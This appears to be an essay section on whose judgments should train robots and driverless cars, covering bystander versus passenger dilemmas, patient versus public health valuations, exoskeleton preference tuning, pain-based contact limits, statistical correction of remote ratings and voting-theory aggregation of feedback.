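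The observers, who had no imagined stake, tended to side with the larger group. With one passenger and five or ten pedestrians at risk, the observers' choices did not differ significantly from the pedestrians'. With one pedestrian and two or more passengers at risk, observers in the panel experiment chose much as the passengers did, but observers in the campus experiment fell between the passengers and the pedestrians.

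Impartial spectators would behave this way if they simply counted lives, but impartial people can also follow other rules. An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry had no more personal stake than Mayer's observers, but it reached a different answer, concluding that "parties involved in the generation of mobility risks must not sacrifice non-involved parties". Under this rule, a car may not kill one pedestrian to save several passengers, because the passengers helped create the danger by travelling in the car.

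People who imagine being pedestrians may be thinking about responsibility as well as their own safety. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, showed 184 people traffic dilemmas in virtual reality. Participants who stood in the road tended to prefer that the car endanger its occupants instead of them. When the car had to endanger one of two groups of pedestrians, they did not favour their own group. If they had only wanted to protect themselves, they would probably have favoured themselves in both cases.

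### How patients and the public value the same illness

For decades, health agencies have had to choose between the judgments of affected people and those of outsiders. To compare treatments, they often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies time by a value for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. A treatment that raises this value from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years gains two QALYs. One way to find the value is the *time trade-off*, in which people say how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with an illness. If someone says eight, the illness has a value of 0.8.

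Patients tend to give health states higher values than other people do. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies and found a small overall difference (d = 0.20). The difference was 0.05 on the time trade-off, or half a year in ten, and there was no significant difference when researchers asked people what risk of death they would accept for a cure.

The gap between patients' and others' values was larger when patients valued their own health (d = 0.67) than when both groups valued the same written description of an illness (d = 0.14). The larger figure comes from only six comparisons, and Peeters cautions that the difference between the two figures is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* separates the choice of whose values to use from the choice of whether people value their own health or a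 description.

In an earlier meta-analysis of 33 articles, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) found no significant difference and concluded that agencies could use either group's preferences. Peeters suggests that they may have introduced errors by including several results from the same study. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call it a "near-universal finding" that patients give their own health higher values than the general population does, so a modest gap seems likely.

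In medicine, affected people usually find their situation less bad than outsiders expect. But in the medical evacuation experiment, the people the robot carried felt less safe than the bystanders. Given both findings, a developer can't assume that affected people will always be the harsher judges.

### Why their values differ

Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed the arguments in 82 articles. The best-known explanation for the gap between how patients and healthy people rate life with a disability is adaptation. For example, a cyclist who loses the use of his legs may take up wheelchair sport and become good at it. Healthy people often don't foresee this, so they underrate his quality of life.

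People can also adapt by lowering their expectations. Some philosophers give the example of a slave who says he is happy, although slavery still harms him. A woman with a walking frame who has stepped aside for a robot every morning for a year may rate the encounter as fine. She is probably right that it no longer upsets her, but that doesn't show that the robot should keep making her step aside.

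Healthy people also imagine illness inaccurately. They focus on what they would lose and on the shock of becoming ill, and overlook the parts of life that would stay the same. Someone imagining a ride in a driverless taxi may likewise think about the empty driver's seat and forget that they would spend most of the trip reading.

People also judge from different starting points. Someone in full health may think paralysis on one side of the body is almost as bad as the same paralysis with loss of speech, but being able to speak makes an enormous difference to a patient who has the paralysis. Patients, in turn, may find it hard to tell mild conditions apart, because full health has become remote to them.

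Helgesson and colleagues conclude, with some reservations, that patients are the more accurate source because they know more about their own condition. They also argue that being best able to describe an illness doesn't necessarily entitle someone to decide how much of a health budget should go to treating it.

When patients rate life with their illness higher than the public does, this often weakens the case for treating them, though some critics worry that patients would instead exaggerate their suffering to get more treatment. Suppose the public values a year with an illness at 0.5 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health is 1, and patients value it at 0.7. A cure then adds 0.5 QALYs a year by the public's values but only 0.3 by the patients'. A drug that keeps patients alive without curing them adds 0.5 by the public's values and 0.7 by the patients'. Using patients'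 values would therefore favour treatments for some patients and count against treatments for others.

### Why health agencies ask the public

Sweden's benefits agency prefers values from people who have the condition. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses values from the general public, and its manuals call for a representative sample of the UK population. The usual arguments for this are that the public pays for the health service and that anyone might need it. It is also practical, because an agency comparing a migraine drug with a cancer drug needs a common scale, and migraine patients don't necessarily know about cancer.

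NICE takes patients' experience into account through a questionnaire about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. A formula then converts their answers into a single value, weighting each problem according to the public's preferences.

The public's role matters a great deal. The formula NICE had been using came from data collected in the early 1990s. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports how a new formula, based on more recent preferences and better survey methods, would have affected 39 past decisions. For cancer drugs, the cost of gaining one QALY fell by a median of 12%. For drugs that treat other conditions without extending life, such as migraine and psoriasis, it rose by a median of 59%. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new formula, according to Lamb's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*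 (2026), an article for the drug industry's trade association.

Treating migraine now looked like worse value for money, even though migraine had not become less painful. People with migraine could reasonably object to this, but if they set the values themselves, people with cancer could object too.

### Before, during and after the pain

The preferences of affected people can also change over time. In a study published in 1984, the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked women about pain relief before, during and after childbirth. They tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia about a month before the birth, to want it during active labour, and to prefer avoiding it again a month after the birth. The hot–cold empathy gap may explain both changes, because the women were in labour pain only the second time.

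People who bear the harm may also misremember it. Helgesson and colleagues note that people who recall an experience give too much weight to its worst moment and its end. Suppose one session in an exoskeleton causes pain of 7 out of 10 for five minutes, and another causes the same pain followed by five minutes at 3. If a patient's memory averages the worst and last moments, she will remember the first session as a 7 and the second as a 5. She would then prefer the second session, even though it caused more pain overall.

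The moment that best shows a patient's true preference depends on the question. If she tells the exoskeleton to stop, it should stop, even if she agreed beforehand to continue through some discomfort, because it is moving her body and she may know something has gone wrong. Afterwards she can better judge whether the benefits were worth the pain, as long as someone recorded how much it hurt at the time.

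### Can a bystander consent?

A patient can refuse an exoskeleton, and a passenger can decide not to book a driverless taxi, without stopping other people from using them. A pedestrian who doesn't want to meet delivery robots can only stay at home or take another street, so her presence on the pavement is weak evidence that she has agreed to share it with them.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that, for consumers in a well-functioning market, being free to leave makes up for not having a say, but they don't accept this where leaving is hard. The developer also learns very little when a pedestrian leaves. If the people who mind the robot most start avoiding its street, the average rating from those who remain will probably rise.

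On the other hand, if a robot needed every bystander's consent, one person could keep it off the pavement for everyone. Ordinary traffic couldn't meet that standard either. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* suggests considering each person's risk when the decision is made. If flying is safer than going by boat, it is prudent to take the plane, even if it then crashes. By the same reasoning, driverless cars are in a pedestrian's interest if they reduce her risk of injury, even if one later hits her.

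This reasoning works only if her own risk falls. Kallioinen and colleagues raise the possibility that driverless cars would injure fewer people overall, but that more of the injured would be pedestrians. Suppose cars in a town injure 60 occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would change this to 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 70, but someone who only walks would face a 25% higher risk. The change would not be in her interest, and she would have good reason to demand a say before the town approved it.

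Reducing a bystander's risk is not the same as having her consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds. Since bystanders can't each have a veto, the nearest substitute for individual consent is a public decision in which they have real influence, including the power to attach conditions such as a speed limit.

### Which decisions belong to affected people?

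If a pedestrian says a robot frightened her as it passed, or a patient says a robot's grip hurts, a remote rater who thought it looked fine cannot correct them. They are authorities on what they felt, but not on everything they infer from it. The pedestrian may be wrong about how likely the robot was to hit her, and she should be willing to change her mind about that if measurements show otherwise.

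Affected people also have the authority to consent to or refuse what a machine does to their own bodies. An observer may be right that a patient would walk better with her exoskeleton set to a faster pace, but she can still refuse that setting. Her refusal carries less weight if it would shift the danger to someone else. Similarly, a passenger can decline a ride but can't consent on a cyclist's behalf to the car passing closer to save time.

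The people who bear the harm have no special authority over how to divide risk, because people on every side are affected. Passengers and pedestrians, for example, can both truthfully say that their lives are at stake. Letting an unaffected rater choose doesn't avoid the problem. He might try to save the most lives, or he might protect the people who didn't create the danger, but either way he would impose his choice on people who never gave him the right to make it. The decision needs a process that represents every affected group, and a rule that its members could defend without knowing which group they would belong to.

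The same is true of much smaller risks. If the delivery robot's operator responds to complaints by moving the robot to the next street, the people who live there will have to step aside instead. Pedestrians on the first street can say how unpleasant the close passes were, but that doesn't entitle them to decide what their neighbours should put up with.

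## How can feedback from people at risk be collected and combined with remote ratings?

People at risk already give feedback when they press a pedal, refuse a setting or complain, so a developer can often record what they do instead of sending them a survey. This usually produces a small, skewed set of judgements alongside a large set from remote raters. Developers can use the small set to correct the large one if both groups have judged some of the same encounters, but they can't recover the views of people who never gave feedback.

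### A car that learns from its driver's corrections

In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested a system that controls a car's speed while a person steers. The ordinary version slows down for bends and keeps to the speed limit. A driver who wants a different speed can use the pedals or change the set speed with a lever, but must repeat the correction on every trip. The adaptive version records these corrections and changes its planned speed for the stretch of road where the driver made them.

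Suppose the car slows to 70 km/h before a village, and the driver holds it at 80 for 100 metres with the accelerator. People react late, so whatever annoyed her probably began before she pressed the pedal. The software therefore stretches her correction backwards. If the correction ends at distance e, it moves each point at distance d to

d − 0.5 × (e − d)

The software moves the start of a correction back 50 metres and leaves the end where it was. It never moves the start back by more than three seconds of driving, and it stretches corrections less near sharp bends. It then adjusts the speeds so that the stretched correction joins the rest of the drive without a jump.

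People also tend to overcorrect, so the software averages her speed with the car's planned speed and smooths the result. The new planned speed is about 75 km/h. If she uses the pedal to reach 80 again on the next drive, it rises to 77.5. The software copies lever changes directly, without averaging.

In a moving simulator, 43 people drove a 4.5 km country route three times with the ordinary version and then three times with the adaptive one. Their mean satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and satisfaction with the car's speeds rose from 3.06 to 4.14. Their corrections were active for about 55% of the driving time with the ordinary version and 23% with the adaptive one.

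The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Everyone drove the ordinary version first, because the adaptive version needed their corrections, so practice may explain part of the gain. The researchers, most of whom work at Porsche, also recruited the participants in-house, and people may be polite about a colleague's invention. Only regular users of driver assistance could take part, which excluded people who dislike such systems.

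Thirty-four drivers were more satisfied with the adaptive version, three were equally satisfied and six were less satisfied. Only three people preferred the ordinary version's speeds, so at least three of the six less satisfied drivers liked how the adaptive car drove. Several drivers objected mainly to the lack of information. The display could show 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of an earlier correction. Other drivers had pressed a pedal by accident and were irritated by having to undo what the system had learned from it.

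The adaptive version can also learn to break the speed limit if its driver does. The test route runs through a village, where people crossing the road can't give feedback through the pedals as the driver can. The study measured only the drivers' satisfaction, which could rise while pedestrians became less safe.

### What an intervention leaves out

A driver's correction shows where she wanted a different speed and roughly by how much, but not why. She may have been late for work or worried about a child near the kerb. In an earlier study on real roads, Schwager and colleagues asked drivers to label their interventions and found that, when no traffic was involved, most were adjustments to personal taste. The system could handle everything on the simulated route, so the researchers treated every correction there as a preference.

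One proposal for real roads is to sort interventions automatically by cause and learn only from those that a driver repeats over several trips. This would remove most accidental presses, but also the one time a driver braked hard for a child, so developers who use this filter need to send such events to safety engineers.

Methods that learn from interventions usually treat the absence of one as approval. This is risky when passengers have only a stop button, because the uncomfortable passengers in van Elburg and colleagues' study never pressed theirs. A handheld pressure sensor, like the one the factory workers squeezed, can record milder objections, but neither device records the reason for an objection.

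### Letting the wearer tune an exoskeleton

The wearer of a powered exoskeleton can feel changes in how it moves and compare settings within minutes. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller et al., 2019) describes a method that uses these comparisons to optimize the gait of Atalante, an exoskeleton for people with impaired mobility in their legs. After each short walk, the wearer says whether it was better or worse than the previous one. The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a longer step, and the software records the suggested walk as preferred to the one just tried.

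The researchers chose comparisons because people find it hard to give an unfamiliar way of walking a reliable score. Their model assumes that each gait has a hidden value f, which the wearer perceives with some random error. The probability of preferring gait A to gait B is

Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 × σ))

where σ (sigma) is the typical size of the error and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If A is one point better than B, a wearer whose σ is 0.5 will choose A 92% of the time. With a σ of 2, the figure is 64%.

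The software assumes that similar gaits have similar values, so each answer also helps it estimate the value of gaits the wearer hasn't tried. It then spends most of the remaining walks on promising gaits. In the first experiment, the method settled on similar but not identical step lengths for three people.

In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton with 20 comparisons per session. When their five able-bodied participants later compared the tuned settings with random ones, they chose the tuned settings 90.7% of the time. This shows the software learned something, but good standard settings would have been a harder test than random ones.

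*Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes a case in which a prosthesis user tried each setting for 23 seconds and said whether it was better or worse than the one before. The software used these answers to produce an optimised setting, but at the end the user preferred the starting one. This was only one person, and 23 seconds may be too short to get used to an artificial ankle. Still, developers should include the starting setting in the final comparison, since this is easy to do.

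Wearers can also tune a device themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 11 healthy people used a thumbstick to change when a hip exoskeleton pushed. They took 11 minutes on average to find a setting they liked, and their preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride. Walking with the chosen setting took 16.6% less energy than walking with the exoskeleton on but not assisting.

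Shifting the timings by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to the energy saved, so the wearers were probably also choosing for comfort, which an energy measurement would miss. Wearers can also prefer a setting to the alternatives and still have reservations about it. All but one felt less in control of their movements with their chosen assistance than without any.

Both of these hip-exoskeleton studies used healthy participants, and tuning is tiring even for them. Liu and colleagues gave participants a five-minute break after every 15 minutes of walking and limited each day to less than two hours. Someone recovering from a stroke might manage far fewer comparisons. A survey by the same research group, *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), lists learning from few trials among the main challenges.

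The wearers could choose only among settings the researchers had limited in advance, so their preferences couldn't introduce a dangerous one. Liu and colleagues kept every setting within a range they had judged safe, and Tucker and colleagues offered only gaits from a library calculated to be stable.

The wording of a question can change people's feedback even when they are touching the machine they judge. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) had 15 people touch a robot arm that pulled away in one of three ways. A fixed movement that was the same wherever they touched the arm did best when they chose which reflex "felt safest". However, they judged moving the touched part straight back to be the most appropriate reaction. Comparisons from the same people could therefore train either reflex, depending on which question the developer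 asked.

### Complaints from people nearby

Bystanders have no pedal or thumbstick for giving feedback, so they mostly have to complain. In August 2024, people living beside a Waymo car park in San Francisco complained that the driverless taxis were honking at one another at night. Waymo had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. This was useful in traffic, but the cars also honked at each other while parking. Waymo then changed the software.

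A remote rater who watched one of those manoeuvres would probably have approved of the honk because it warned a reversing car. The neighbours objected to the time and frequency of the honking, which a 20-second clip doesn't show.

In Santa Monica in 2025, residents complained about the beeping of reversing Waymo cars at two charging sites. The city ordered the company to stop using the sites overnight, and Waymo went to court. The complaints had to go through a public authority, which can compel a company to respond but can also get into a long dispute with it.

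In both places, the people affected lived next to the problem, knew whose cars were causing it and could complain together. A tourist hit on the ankle by a delivery robot has none of these advantages. The number of complaints therefore depends heavily on who can complain, and a street may produce few because its residents work two jobs or don't know whom to call.

A complaint, like a passenger's comment, isn't a comparison between actions. To get one, the developer can recreate the event in simulation with several alternatives, such as honking, flashing the lights or waiting, and ask the people who complained to compare them. They would be judging a simulation, but with the real event in mind.

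### From volunteers' pain to contact limits

Industrial safety engineers have measured how hard contact must be before volunteers feel pain, and used the measurements to limit how hard a robot may touch anyone.

DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes the best-known study, which Germany's workplace accident insurers funded. Researchers in Mainz pressed a probe with steadily increasing force against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The participants pressed a button when it began to hurt, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). The people writing the standards then picked values from the spread of results.

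Pain thresholds varied widely between participants. On the pad of the index finger, the median threshold was a peak pressure of 185 newtons per square centimetre, but the most sensitive tenth of participants felt pain at 84 or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 341 or more. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than the other participants.

Because pain thresholds vary, a safety specification has to choose whose threshold sets the limit. ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, used the 75th percentile of the thresholds for clamping by a fairly narrow part, as *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains. Three-quarters of people have a threshold at or below that limit, so a contact exactly at the limit would hurt most people. For the fingertip, interpolating between the published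 figures gives a 75th percentile of roughly 250 newtons per square centimetre, about three times the pressure that already hurts the most sensitive tenth of people.

These limits are based on pain, and they probably also protect healthy adults well from injury. The Mainz researchers found 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. Other experiments suggest that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load at which pain starts. The biomechanical study raises the question of whether limits based on pain are too strict, since they make robots slow.

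The specification took its other limits, for impacts and blunt contacts, from older literature and treated them as provisional. To replace them, researchers at the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg tested 112 volunteers at 28 body sites. They clamped each site with increasing force, or struck it with a pendulum at increasing speed, until the volunteer reported slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense up before an impact.

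The Magdeburg researchers' proposed limits again use the 75th percentile, this time for a workforce that is 70% male. On parts of the body where women have lower pain thresholds than men, a contact at such a limit would hurt more than three-quarters of the women. A factory with mostly female workers could use the same statistical model to calculate lower limits.

According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the results went to the standards committees. ISO (2025) moved most of the 2016 specification's requirements into a revised standard, ISO 10218-2, and put contact limits in an annex marked "informative", which means the annex itself imposes no requirements. Trade unions could take part in the drafting, along with manufacturers, employers and safety bodies. Workers could therefore contribute both as subjects in the experiments and as representatives in the drafting.

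The standard applies only to industrial workplaces. It excludes medical and care robots (such as a patient's exoskeleton), robots that serve the public (such as delivery robots) and machines that carry people (such as driverless taxis). Simply applying its limits to these machines would be unwise, because the volunteers were healthy adults who had agreed to the test and could stop it, and DGUV warns that the Mainz results don't readily transfer to sick people.

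### People who never answer

Every channel that relies on people to respond misses some of those whose feedback matters most. A pedestrian who has just broken her hip is unlikely to fill in the operator's survey. She may later speak only to her lawyer, and the robot's camera may not have recorded her fall. Hospitals and insurers can tell the developer about such injuries even if the injured person never does.

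Riders choose whether to keep riding, so their ratings can overrepresent satisfied people. Suppose 1,000 people try a driverless taxi, and 700 rate it 6 out of 7 while 300 rate it 3. The average is 5.1. If 200 of the unhappy riders never come back, the average among the remaining riders rises to 5.6, although nobody's ride has improved. The company would have to survey former riders to learn why the average rose.

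Employees have a different reason to stay silent. A worker who is frightened by a new robot arm may not say so because she worries that her manager will think she is difficult or bad at her job. A union or an outside safety body could collect the answers and pass on only the totals, though in a team of four the manager might still guess who objected.

### Correcting 10,000 ratings with 100

Suppose remote raters have scored 10,000 recorded encounters with a delivery robot, with an average of 4.0 out of 7. The operator picks 100 of these encounters at random and manages to get a rating from the pedestrian who was there. On average, the pedestrians' ratings are 0.8 points lower than the remote ratings of the same encounters, and the gap has a standard deviation of 1.0. The corrected average is

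4.0 + (−0.8) = 3.2

This is a simple case of *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical method that normally uses a few trusted measurements to correct many predictions from an AI model. Here, remote ratings take the place of the model's predictions.

Two sources of chance affect the result, the choice of the 10,000 clips and the choice of the 100. If the remote ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is

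√(1.2² / 10,000 + 1.0² / 100) ≈ 0.10

so the true average for pedestrians probably lies between 3.0 and 3.4. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 shared encounters. Another 90,000 remote ratings would hardly reduce it.

The operator could also ignore the remote raters and average the pedestrians' 100 ratings. If those have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error would be 0.15, and the operator would need 225 pedestrians to match the precision of the corrected estimate. The remote ratings are useful because they rise and fall with the pedestrians' ratings from one encounter to the next, even though they are too high. If they didn't, the gap would vary as much as the ratings, and the correction would not reduce the number of pedestrians needed.

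The calculation assumes 100 different pedestrians. If ten people rated ten encounters each, and half of the variance in the gap came from differences between people, the standard error would be about 0.23. Collecting more ratings from the same ten people would reduce it only slightly.

### Why one correction may not be enough

An average can be right while the correction is wrong for every kind of behaviour. Suppose the 10,000 encounters include 2,000 close passes, which the pedestrians minded far more than the remote raters did:

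| Kind of pass | Encounters | Remote average | Pedestrians' gap | True pedestrian average | After subtracting 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 4.1 | −0.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Close | 2,000 | 3.6 | −2.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The overall gap is still −0.8 and the overall average is still 3.2. But if the operator bans anything pedestrians rate below 2.5 and relies on the single correction, it would allow the close pass, although its true rating is 1.6.

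A uniform shift would not help in training either, because it cancels out when scores are compared. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the corrected scores imply that pedestrians prefer the ordinary pass 62% of the time, but the true figure is 88%.

The operator can fix this by measuring the gap separately for each kind of pass. About 20 of the 100 randomly chosen encounters would be close passes. If the gap among them has a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of their average gap is 0.18. Deliberately choosing 50 close passes would reduce this to 0.11. The operator would then need to weight close passes at their true share of 20% when calculating the overall average.

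This works only for differences the operator thought to look for. If pedestrians with guide dogs dislike the ordinary pass too, their gap is hidden in the −0.5 unless someone records who had a dog.

Rare injuries are even harder to detect. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 causes an injury that the camera doesn't record. A random sample of 100 encounters has about a 90% chance of including none of these, and the operator would need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Including one would barely change the average. If an injured pedestrian's rating is three points below the remote rater's, injuries at this rate lower the overall average by only 0.003 points.

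The standard error of 0.10 does not reflect this, because it measures only the uncertainty about the average. A larger survey would not help either if the injured people don't answer it. The operator has to count injuries separately, using force sensors, incident reports and medical records.

### Weights, separate models and fixed limits

If a developer pools 10,000 comparisons from remote raters with 100 from pedestrians, 99% of the reward model's training data comes from the remote raters. Counting each pedestrian's answer 100 times would give the two groups equal influence, but one pedestrian's mistaken button press would then count as much as 100 remote answers.

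In the formula for exoskeleton wearers, Tucker and colleagues allow σ to differ between answers. A developer could therefore weight feedback more subtly by giving remote answers a larger σ, so that each one changes the model less. That helps with random mistakes but not with a consistent error, such as underestimating how much a grip hurts.

Weighting by stake is a different matter, since it concerns whose interests count and not whose answers are accurate. Suppose the developer has learned these values for a customer waiting for lunch and a pedestrian in the robot's way:

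| What the robot does | Customer | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 2 | 4.5 |
| Slows down | 3.5 | 5 |
| Keeps its speed and passes close | 7 | 2 |

With equal weights, the fast, close pass scores higher, averaging 4.5 against 4.25 for slowing down. If the pedestrian's weight is more than about 1.17 times the customer's, slowing down scores higher, which changes what the robot learns. There may be a strong moral case for giving her extra weight, but it doesn't determine how much. A single weighted score also hides the disagreement from anyone who later inspects the system.

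Training a separate reward model for each role lets a developer see that the fast pass is excellent for one person and bad for the other, and look for a fourth option. This requires enough feedback from each role, which may be difficult to get from wheelchair users or children. A compromise is to train a single model on everyone's feedback and give it information about each judge, as Fang and colleagues did with questionnaire answers, so that it can learn what the roles have in common from all of them. Fang and colleagues left out age, gender and cultural background to avoid contributing to discrimination, but a developer who needs to know how a robot affects children would have to include age.

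Even with separate models, the robot needs a rule for choosing an action. One proposal is *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst-off group does best. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, a version for language models. In the table, the lowest value is 2 for stopping, 3.5 for slowing down and 2 for the fast pass, so the robot would slow down.

But comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point. If the developer added 3 to all the pedestrian's values, the lowest values would become 2, 3.5 and 5, and maximin would choose the fast pass, the option she likes least. To use maximin sensibly, the developer has to put the models on a common scale, for example by also asking people in each role which behaviours are barely acceptable and setting those to zero. With a weighted average, adding a constant to one model's values doesn't change which option is chosen,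 but multiplying them by a constant can.

Fixed injury limits come before any of these calculations. For example, the developer could use Paez-Granados and Billard's crash tests to cap the robot's speed near pedestrians at 1.5 metres per second. This would rule out faster passes, however many customers liked them. The exoskeleton researchers likewise restricted the settings that a wearer could try.

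A limit of this kind stays the same whoever answers a survey, and a reward model can't override it to make deliveries faster. Engineers set it by choosing whose bodies to measure and which percentile to use. A robot that brushes against every pedestrian just below the pain limit would still comply, so the developer needs people's ratings to find out that they hate it.

### Borrowing from voting theory

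*Social choice theory* is the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI developers should use it to handle conflicting feedback, because ordinary training already combines people's preferences using a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

The rule for combining ratings depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If the software shows every pair of options equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by the share of comparisons each one wins. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting method that gives each option points based on its place in each voter's ranking.

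Suppose 55 customers rank the fast pass first, slowing down second and stopping last, while 45 pedestrians rank slowing down first, stopping second and the fast pass last. If the developer asks them to compare only the fast pass and slowing down, the fast pass wins 55% of the comparisons and the robot learns to pass fast.

If the developer adds clips of the robot stopping, the fast pass still wins 55% of its comparisons, but slowing down now wins 72.5% because raters always prefer it to stopping. The robot therefore learns to slow down, even though no rater ranked stopping first or changed their mind.

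This happened to help the pedestrians, but other clips could hurt them. Suppose the developer instead adds an even closer fast pass, which the customers prefer to slowing down and the pedestrians like least. The original fast pass then wins 77.5% of its comparisons, and slowing down wins 45%. Whoever chooses the clips can therefore decide what the robot learns, even if every pedestrian takes part and every vote counts equally.
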